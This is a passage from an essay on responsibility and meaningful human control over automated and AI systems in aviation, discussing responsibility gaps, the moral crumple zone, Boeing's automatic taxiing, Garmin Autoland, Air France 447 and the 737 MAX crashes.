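Kiener admits that this abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical but choosing only a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. The captain is the easiest person to choose, and may then become what M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

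People can avoid leaving nobody responsible by accepting responsibility voluntarily. Nyholm and Lang propose this for opaque AI in healthcare, where those involved would take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design. Before selling a diversion program, a manufacturer could announce that it will answer for any fault in the ranking that a competent crew could not have detected. Turning to the manufacturer first would then be neither arbitrary nor unfair. Captains already do something similar when they accept command of a flight, although few could answer for a model's training data.

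Critics may reply that answerability is a poor substitute for blame, and that passengers who hear 20 people explain that they did their best have still found nobody responsible. Kiener responds that a fair system of answering would build trust and encourage care, so his critics need to show what else blame would add. If the answers revealed that a tester had ignored a warning, blame would still be appropriate. His response is convincing for the valley landing, where many people owe the passengers an answer even though nobody may deserve blame for the injuries. The absence of a culprit becomes troubling mainly when nobody has the knowledge or willingness to answer them.

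### Whether the machine could be responsible

Some philosophers would add the program itself to the list. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) explores how far we can hold machines responsible, and Danaher reports that Tigard considers some kinds of responsibility appropriate for some machines. Christian List compares AI systems to group agents such as companies, an idea that *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) also discusses. A company has no feelings or body, but we hold it responsible for what it does without insisting that every corporate act be reduced to the acts of individual employees. If a company can be responsible, then lacking a human mind is not enough to rule out a machine.

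The comparison with companies is serious, but it depends on features that a diversion program lacks. A company has directors who can explain its decisions, apologise and change its policies. It also has money, so a fine gives its owners a reason to behave better. The program owns nothing and has nothing to lose. Champagne argues that a machine that feels no pain cannot be deterred and has no reason to care that others care. Vallor and Vierkant likewise see a "vulnerability gap" between people and AI systems.

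A program might be able to produce an explanation of its ranking, particularly if it includes a language model. That could help the investigators, but answering for a harm also involves acknowledging a duty to the people who suffered it and committing to do better. A frozen model can't make that commitment, because it will recommend the valley airport again whenever it receives the same data, however severely anyone criticises it.

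Blaming the program would also suit the people who had the most control over it. A manufacturer could condemn the old version, release a new one and avoid explaining why its tests had included so few unusual winds. The purpose of withdrawing or retraining the model is to repair a fault, though it may look like a punishment. People have to decide on the repair and pay for it, and the injured passengers can fairly ask them why they did not make it sooner.

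## What counts as real human control of a flight

A diversion program only advises, but other systems steer, brake, talk to air traffic controllers or land without anyone touching the controls. Their makers often argue that people remain in control because the crew can switch the system off. The most developed account of why an off switch may not be enough comes from a debate about weapons.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

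In the 2010s, many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but nobody had defined the phrase precisely enough for engineers to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that also covers civilian machines. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons and was their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces stops them from helping a person in the street doesn't meet the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed doesn't meet the second.

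Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, which gives them two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. They give the example of a program that fails this condition. It seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The diversion model in the valley landing had a similar fault, because its rating of the airport hardly changed when the wind came from a dangerous direction.

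The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that other people may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

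Neither condition requires a person to be at the controls. A designer or commander can control a machine from a distance and hours in advance by making sure it operates only in situations it can handle. An airport could likewise give self-driving baggage trucks their own lanes if the trucks could not drive safely around people on foot.

The account has two weaknesses as a test for aircraft. It sets no threshold for how reliably a system must track reasons, and it does not specify whose reasons count, as long as they are human. A diversion program that served the airline's schedule could pass the tracking condition while ignoring the captain's concerns. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. People must still argue about which reasons the system should follow.

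### What an override needs

Like the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, this account requires more than a stop button. A person may be "in the loop" and still lack the information or the options to change anything that matters. To use an override well, a pilot must be alert enough to notice the problem and have the information to recognise it as a mistake, enough time to act, and the skill to do better by hand. If each of these conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones do, the override prevents the harm in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴), even if the button always works.

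A reliable system can also make its override less useful. Pilots who have seen the system succeed many times have little reason to watch it closely, and they get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over.

Before a flight, pilots can check whether their equipment will allow them to do what they ought to do, and van den Hoven has argued that they should. A pilot who skips this check may be responsible for a collision even if the system later leaves no way to avoid it, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of what they would need to know. If those people failed in their duties, they may be responsible instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make the pilot's check reasonably easy.

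### Boeing's automatic taxiing system

Boeing has been researching a system that drives an airliner between the gate and the runway. According to EASA, it receives the ground controller's radio instructions, reads them back and plans a route. The crew check the route on a display and activate the system, which then controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles, and it then stops, follows them or goes round them. One pilot monitors the system and can override or disconnect it at any time.

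The controller and the crew make the main decision, where the aircraft should go, while the system controls how it responds to a baggage truck on the way. A pilot could intervene, but might not have time. At 30 knots, the highest taxi speed in EASA's description, an aircraft covers about 15 metres a second and needs 60 metres to stop with firm braking of 2 metres per second squared. A pilot who takes two seconds to react needs about 90 metres in all, and one who first spends three seconds wondering whether the system has detected the truck needs about 137. At 10 knots, the limit in turns, those distances fall to about 17 and 32 metres. Slowing the aircraft near other traffic would therefore give the pilot more control than a larger disconnect button would.

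The automatic readback is the one exception to the crew's power to override. Pilots repeat a clearance so that the controller can catch anything they misheard. Boeing's system does this without asking the crew for approval, so they can correct a wrong readback only after the controller has heard it. EASA's paper acknowledges that automating the readback gives some of the crew's authority to the machine.

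A correct readback by the system could also mislead the controller. A pilot's readback of "hold short of the runway" shows that a person on the flight deck knows where to stop, but the system's shows only that the software registered the instruction. The crew restores some of this assurance by checking the route before they activate the system. But controllers can change a clearance while the aircraft is moving, and EASA's example does not mention the crew confirming the route again when the system adjusts it. One good safeguard in the design is that the aircraft stops before every hold-short point unless the clearance expressly allows it to continue, so a missed instruction usually leaves it waiting in a safe place.

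EASA's paper places the system at Level 2A, in which the user keeps full authority, although the readback alone would fit Level 2B. The paper classifies a system by the level it most closely resembles, even if one or two of its features belong to a higher level. This is practical, but the label does not show the small transfer of authority. Crews would learn more from a list of every action that takes effect before a pilot can stop it.

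The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. EASA's paper makes the pilots responsible for checking that the airport maps are current, reading notices about closures and judging whether conditions suit the system. Pilots can do all of this, but they can't tell whether the lidar would detect a thin tow bar in heavy rain. Somebody at Boeing has to know whether it would, and accept that people may hold Boeing responsible if it doesn't.

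### Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot

Proxima is a hypothetical virtual co-pilot that would help one person fly a large airliner. An EASA task force invented it because industry had not yet offered a compelling example of Level 2 AI outside research. In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails while a lone pilot is descending towards Frankfurt, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Meanwhile, Proxima can program the flight computer, talk to controllers, lower the landing gear and deal with the failure.

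EASA expects the pilot in command to have much the same role as in a two-pilot crew, but accepts that automating certain decisions partly reduces the pilot's authority. The pilot is supposed to oversee these decisions and can override them.

Proxima does more as the pilot gets busier, which is also when the pilot has the least attention for supervising it. A pilot flying an approach by hand could easily miss a wrong altitude in Proxima's reply to a controller. Captains face a similar difficulty today when they are flying and rely on the first officer to handle the radio, but the first officer holds a licence, has a legal duty to the flight and can explain a mistake afterwards. Proxima would take over much of the first officer's work but could not take over that duty. In EASA's scenario, the only other person who helps supervise Proxima is the air traffic controller, who should tell the pilot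 if it seems to be malfunctioning. A controller who hears only the radio could not detect most faults.

Proxima would also monitor the pilot for overload or incapacitation and adjust its help accordingly. Cameras and sensors could track gaze, pupils, grip, sweating and perhaps brain activity. If the software wrongly classed a struggling pilot as fit, the override would be left to someone who could not use it. If it wrongly classed a fit pilot as incapacitated, the pilot would have to notice the change and take tasks back in the middle of an emergency. Shifting authority during a task is safe only if the pilot always knows which functions the software is controlling.

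### What a second pilot contributes

EASA has studied two ways of flying airliners with fewer pilots. It defines extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) as flights in which one pilot is at the controls for long periods of cruise while the others rest. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one person flies from start to finish. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks of both for the agency. According to AIN (2025), an aviation news service, the project's report concluded that with current cockpits, one pilot could not be shown to be as safe as two.

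AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce: incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, adds workload, security and small threats that grow into errors when nobody deals with them. Most of these risks affect the pilot's ability to use an override. A sleeping pilot will not notice a fault, and an overloaded one may notice it too late. The resting pilot could help only after waking up, reaching the controls and understanding what had happened.

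A second pilot protects a flight better against illness than against mistakes in judgement. If each pilot had a one in 10,000 chance of falling seriously ill on a flight, and the illnesses were unrelated, both would fall ill on only one flight in 100 million. Mistakes in judgement are less independent. Two pilots who read the same persuasive ranking may both accept it, and Skitka's pairs of students made as many automation errors as students working alone. A crew may also fail to act on a second pilot's warning. At Überlingen, a copilot twice pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the Tupolev kept descending.

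IFALPA concludes that the risks of one-pilot cruise are intolerable. This goes further than the finding it quotes, because failing to prove that two arrangements are equally safe does not prove that one is intolerable. But the burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove a pilot, and so far they have not met it. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before reconsidering the rules, EASA wants flight decks to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups. A real Proxima would include several of these.

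The FAA decided in September 2026 to stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. One reason, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), was that these jets had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified under the rules for smaller aeroplanes. Both groups were flying with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure what a second pilot adds. The FAA's other reason is more relevant to control. The exemptions depended on special training and checks, but its review found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device and falsified checks. A regulator that lets equipment and training replace a pilot must also make sure the training takes place.

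### The King Air that landed itself

A second pilot offers little protection when the same event disables both. In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots stopped answering controllers, and almost four hours later the aircraft crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to the trade publication The Air Current, that accident directly inspired Emergency Autoland, a system made by the avionics company Garmin. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start automatically if the pilots stop responding. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026).

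Autoland is conventional automation, not machine learning. The Air Current calls it deterministic, and Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, describes an algorithm that weighs criteria such as fuel and runway length. But the OECD's incident monitor lists the Denver landing under the title *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025). The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI, since EASA's broad definition also includes some systems built on fixed rules.

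On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The aircraft's Autoland system flew it to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. This was the system's first use in a real emergency. Its synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

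The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, called that announcement incorrect. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a statement from the company's chief executive, who said that both pilots put on oxygen masks at once, the system engaged automatically, and the pilots then decided to leave it on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He said they monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

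There is good evidence that the pilots were conscious. Another pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* describes a video of two people leaving the aircraft unaided, and firefighters reported that nobody needed treatment. The claim that the pilots deliberately kept Autoland on rests mainly on the operator's word. The FAA's first statement, quoted by Good Morning America (2025), mentioned only lost communication and Autoland's activation. The National Transportation Safety Board was still deciding whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Garmin later said the system had performed as expected, and AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) accepts the operator's account. That account is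 probably true, but the operator has an interest in defending its crew.

It is less clear how Autoland started. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which covers the first three aircraft types to have the system, a loss of pressure triggers an emergency descent. The system then checks whether the pilots respond, and takes over only if they don't. AvBrief describes the same sequence for the King Air. The pilots may therefore have had a chance to stop Autoland before it began, and the operator's statement does not explain whether they deliberately let it start.

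### Who controlled the King Air

If the operator's account is right, the software selected the airport and the route, and the pilots decided to accept them. That was a real decision, because they could have cancelled Autoland and flown the aircraft themselves. The approved flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the operator cited section 91.3, which lets the pilot in command depart from the rules in an emergency.

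The pilots could only leave Autoland on or cancel it altogether. The Air Current reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. The tower controller heard no human voice from the King Air, so treated it as an aircraft without a radio and cleared it to land on any runway "if you can hear me". The crew would apparently have had to give up automatic flying to speak to the tower.

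The pilots may also have lacked information about Autoland's limits. It does not check notices of closed runways, avoid other traffic or change its route when a controller asks. It also isn't programmed to abandon a landing and try again, and The Air Current notes that the flight manual supplement does not mention this. A pilot who expected it to climb away from a blocked runway might have waited too long to take over.

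The pilots also had no good way to compare the system's reliability with their own. Garmin got Autoland certified to a lower standard than airliners' automatic landing systems by arguing that a flight without a working pilot would probably end in disaster anyway. It declined to tell The Air Current which requirements regulators had relaxed. To use invented figures, if Autoland failed once in 100 landings, it would turn near-certain death into a 1% risk for passengers whose only pilot was unconscious. For two alert pilots who would crash once in 1,000 such flights, leaving it on would make the flight ten times as dangerous. But if ice, mountains and the unexplained failure had raised their own risk to one in 50, Autoland would have halved it.

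Autoland tracked the most important reason, getting the people on board safely to the ground. It did not track the fact that the pilots were awake, so it sent controllers false information and restricted the radio as if nobody competent could use it. Tracing was also incomplete, because Garmin's engineers understood the system's limits but had not designed it with alert pilots in mind, while the pilots accepted responsibility for the flight without necessarily knowing those limits. This closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and the commander. A mode that let a conscious crew use the radio, together with a page in the manual on what the system can't do, would have given the pilots much better control.

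### When a machine should overrule a pilot

There is also a case for giving people less power to intervene. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it reduces the errors that arise when people and machines share a task. One such error, setting an autopilot to the wrong mode, probably caused a 1992 Airbus crash that killed 87 people. Computers already manage jet engines more consistently than pilots could. Garmin kept passengers away from the flight controls for a similar reason, because a frightened passenger could easily turn a safe automatic landing into a crash.

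Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which is also conventional automation, goes further by taking control from the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting such a system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by the last moment when recovery is possible, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and could not have responded to an ordinary warning.

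A rough calculation shows why the override makes sense here. If an unnecessary pull-up causes a crash once in 10,000 times and a necessary one always prevents a crash, the system saves lives on balance whenever the chance of hitting the ground is higher than about one in 10,000. By the time it acts, that chance is normally far higher, because an alert pilot would already have turned away. The system also satisfies the tracking condition, since pilots almost never have a reason to hit a mountain. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and the pilot can cancel a recovery.

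Pilots reply that the machine may be wrong about the situation, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. IFALPA argues that pilots manage risk on every flight by adapting to changes in the weather, the aircraft's systems and passengers' behaviour. An automatic override can adapt only in ways its designers foresaw. In January 2009, the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines over New York and deliberately landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. A system that forced the nose up to avoid the surface could have stalled the aircraft.

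These replies are strong objections to broad overrides but weaker objections to narrow ones. There is a good case for letting a machine overrule a pilot if it detects the danger reliably, nobody has time to discuss it, and the pilot could hardly have a good reason for continuing. Choosing a diversion airport meets none of these conditions. A program that could force a captain to land at the airport it selected would do passengers more harm than good.

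The hardest case is a pilot who means to crash. In March 2015, the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An automatic override that the pilot can cancel would not prevent this. Respecting the pilot's reasons would be absurd here, because the reasons that count are the passengers'. However, such crashes are so rare that an override no pilot could cancel would save lives overall only if its own fatal errors were even rarer.

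### Whether responsibility should follow authority

In *AI in aviation* (2026), a World Economic Forum essay, Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong warns that people can carry formal responsibility for a result they could not influence, because they lacked time, information or the technical ability to step in. Yi argues that accountability should follow the chain of decisions, from the designer who set a system's objectives to the regulator who approved its use. Yi also proposes that regulators specify in advance which decisions a machine may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency, subject to later review.

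Some companies would rather keep the present arrangement. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot that could eventually fly a cargo aircraft with nobody on board. Its executive Brandon Suarez told The Air Current that a remote pilot in command would still be responsible and accountable, because aviation is set up that way and the company does not want to change it. One advantage is that a trained person always has the job of looking after the whole flight. But Suarez also asks what information and capability a person must have before others can fairly hold them accountable. A company that cannot provide these should not hold someone responsible for its product just because they are called the pilot in command.

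When authority moves, the different kinds of responsibility need different treatment. The captain can keep the duty to look after the passengers, as happens when the first officer flies. Blame should depend on who had practical control. If Boeing's system reads a clearance back to the controller incorrectly, the pilots are not to blame, because they could not stop it. The monitoring pilot may well be to blame if the system moves the aircraft towards a truck that has been in plain view for 20 seconds. If the King Air had crashed, it could have been fair to require the pilots to explain why they left Autoland on, and Garmin to explain why the manual did not mention that Autoland cannot go round. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system.

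If manufacturers shared the blame, pilots would still answer for anything a competent pilot could have noticed and corrected. They could not escape blame merely by pointing out that the machine was in charge, which reduces the risk that they would watch less carefully. The manufacturer's incentives deserve as much attention, because a manufacturer that can shift blame by fitting an off switch has little reason to make sure that a pilot could use it in time.

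Sharing responsibility with a pilot becomes harder as the pilot's role shrinks. EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 covers operations in which the user is remote or takes no part at all. Nobody could then claim that a person on board was ready to step in. Meaningful control would depend on decisions people make before departure about where the aircraft may fly, what it may do when something fails and when it must stay on the ground. Those people would need to understand the system well enough to defend their decisions, and to know beforehand that they will have to defend them.

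## Blame and liability after an accident

After a crash, journalists, investigators, airlines and courts all examine what the pilots did. Journalists often form a view within days. Investigators try to prevent similar accidents, the airline decides whether to discipline the crew, and courts decide whether anyone committed a crime and who must compensate the victims. Accidents involving older automation are the best evidence of how they might treat a pilot who had followed an AI recommendation.

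### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology in the same way. A pilot or driver who had limited control takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, and the system keeps its good reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how companies design and certify equipment and how the press reports accidents.

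Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The aircraft had no AI systems. Ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The flight computers also changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. One of the copilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

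Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and at first this crew had enough height to do so. But the cockpit made the problem hard to recognise. The two sidesticks moved independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

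The French investigators found in 2012 that the cockpit's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses had all contributed to the accident. American news reports focused on the pilots, according to Elish. In one typical report, readers learned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes.

Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A regulator could repeat this mistake by approving a diversion program on condition that a pilot checks every recommendation, because any error the pilot missed would then count as the pilot's.

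Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to take the blame after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which they seemed able to intervene. A crash after a diversion would be such an accident, because it would be clear that the captain had chosen the airport.

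Flight 447 is a less clear example of the moral crumple zone than Elish's summary of the idea suggests. She accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, and she studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. To show that people blamed the pilots too much, we would need to know how much blame the pilots deserved, which newspaper headlines cannot establish. The moral crumple zone describes where blame tends to go, but judging a particular pilot still requires the details of the flight.

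### What the French courts decided

French judges have disagreed about those details. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 per death (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

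Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults of Airbus and Air France. Airbus underestimated the danger of the Pitot tube failures and was slow to warn airlines about them. It did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident, and in the first seconds its cockpit display did not explain the origin of the failure. Air France trained its crews inadequately and failed to learn from their reports of similar icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

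Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident. The court rejected this because it believed better information and training would have allowed the crew to react correctly. The pilots' mistakes therefore did not break the causal link between the companies' negligence and the deaths. The court's reasoning is close to a legal version of Elish's argument.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The pilots had died and only the companies were on trial, so the phrase does not measure the pilots' share of responsibility. The court described the companies' contribution as indirect but certain. In its statement *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the ruling as recognition that the crash was more than an isolated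 human error.

The convictions are not final, because both companies are appealing to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicts the decisions of 2019 and 2023. But the case already shows that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, although it took the victims' families and the pilots' union almost 17 years to get a criminal court to place blame beyond the pilots.

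### Whether pilots accept the blame with the job

A related argument applies to every flight, including those without accidents. Airline pilots still have ultimate legal responsibility, but automation has taken over much of their practical power to decide and act. When something unexpected happens, they may lack both the authority and the practised skill to meet that responsibility. Sharing it with the technology could make the problem worse, because pilots would practise even less and automation handles unexpected events poorly. On this view, designers should instead give pilots back direct control, which pilots learn to use by gradually mastering the aircraft.

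The argument works better for flight controls than for diversions. A captain with a diversion program still has full power to choose another airport. But the program can weaken the captain's ability to choose well if crews stop comparing airports for themselves.

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that captains choose the role. They train for years, know that the law makes them responsible, and receive higher pay and status in return. The European Cockpit Association presents final authority as a trust that pilots willingly accept.

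In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a senior commander should accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous military robots do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They compare the commander to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' actions even when those actions can't be traced to the captain. The commander's informed consent is meant to make the arrangement fair, and a commander who felt uneasy about it would have a good reason not to deploy the robots.

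Kiener objects that a person who has done nothing wrong does not become blameworthy by agreeing to accept blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot Harm*, reply that the robot could not have acted unless somebody had vouched for it and switched it on. They think this indirect fault is enough for blame when the person has knowingly accepted it.

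Kiener has the better argument about blame. People can promise to explain a harm or pay for it, but that promise doesn't make them careless if they acted carefully. Captains fairly receive pay and status for looking after passengers and answering for decisions, but this doesn't make them guilty of a fault hidden in a model's training data.

Consent is also a weak basis for blaming a captain who uses an AI adviser. The captain usually did not choose the program, may not be free to refuse it, and rarely knows what its makers failed to test. Champagne and Tonkens's conditions fit an airline executive much better, because an executive can demand the test results and decide not to deploy the program. Their proposal also covers only machines that make their own decisions, whereas the captain still chooses the airport.

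Pilots' organisations take a similar position. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* accepts that pilots remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions, provided they have a matching degree of control and understanding. It warns that if the division of liability between pilot and system is unclear, people may act to avoid liability instead of seeking the best outcome.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

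Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. It was the first 737 MAX to crash, and its pilots had accepted command without knowing that the aircraft had a system that could repeatedly push its nose down. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The system, called MCAS, was conventional software, not AI. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted farther forward, tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. If a sensor indicated such an angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. The pilots could stop MCAS by pressing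 the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they let go.

Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. It expected pilots to treat any unwanted movement of the stabiliser as a fault they already knew and to turn off the electric trim. A different Lion Air crew had done this on the same aircraft the evening before the crash and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. The Ethiopian crew followed part of it and turned off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently turned the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

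Some people blamed the pilots early. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told reporters that in some cases crews had not completely followed procedures. The next month, Sam Graves, a senior Republican on the congressional transport committee, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined what Boeing had expected pilots to do. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate the false sensor reading, which in the accidents also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes the Ethiopian pilots facing a "cacophony of alarms". The accident crews did not react as Boeing had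 assumed. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions but did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once.

Later inquiries found more faults in the design and its approval. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash criticised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information given to pilots. It also listed faulty maintenance and weaknesses in the crew's flying and communication. In 2020, a congressional committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

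The pilots' actions still mattered. When Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS alone in 2022, the NTSB objected that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. Both findings can be true, because a manufacturer can be wrong to rely on pilots to prevent an accident even if they were able to prevent it.

### How the Boeing cases ended

American prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, who argued that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

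In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Judge Reed O'Connor rejected a replacement deal later that year. The U.S. Department of Justice reached another agreement with the company in May 2025 and asked the judge to dismiss the charge, which he did on 6 November. According to Fortune (2025), Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures.

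O'Connor believed he had no power to refuse the deal, although he said it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). In March 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights (Fifth Circuit, 2026). In May, it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026).

The American charge against Boeing was for deceiving a regulator, not for causing 346 deaths, so no American criminal court decided whether the company's design or assumptions were to blame for the crashes. France convicted two companies of manslaughter but collected very little money. The United States collected a great deal without convicting anyone. The families did not get a quick answer from the criminal courts in either country about who was responsible.

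### What carries over to AI advice

A diversion program is easier for a crew to overrule than MCAS, because it only suggests an airport instead of moving the aircraft itself, and the captain normally has minutes instead of seconds to decide. But its mistakes may be harder to find. Engineers could read all of MCAS's rules, which they cannot do with a neural network, and a bad ranking of airports has no visible sign like the nose drop that MCAS caused.

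The clearest lesson is that a company that overestimates pilots also underestimates the danger of a failure, so its product receives less scrutiny. Certification rules separate "major" failures from more serious "hazardous" ones partly by whether a crew can still do its job accurately. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, and the Paris court criticised Airbus for keeping the Pitot failure in that category instead of "hazardous". The same could happen if a manufacturer rated bad diversion advice as a minor problem because it assumed a pilot would surely notice it. The manufacturer should have to test that assumption with ordinary crews amid the distractions of an emergency.

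The crashes also show that people can be responsible for a system only if they know it exists. If an airline added a new factor to its ranking, such as the cost of stranded passengers, without telling its captains, it could not fairly blame them for failing to allow for it.

### Safety investigations and trials

Under ICAO's Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB told the US Senate that it issues recommendations and is not a regulator. US law bars the use of the NTSB's reports on the causes of an accident in lawsuits for damages, but the parties can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect.

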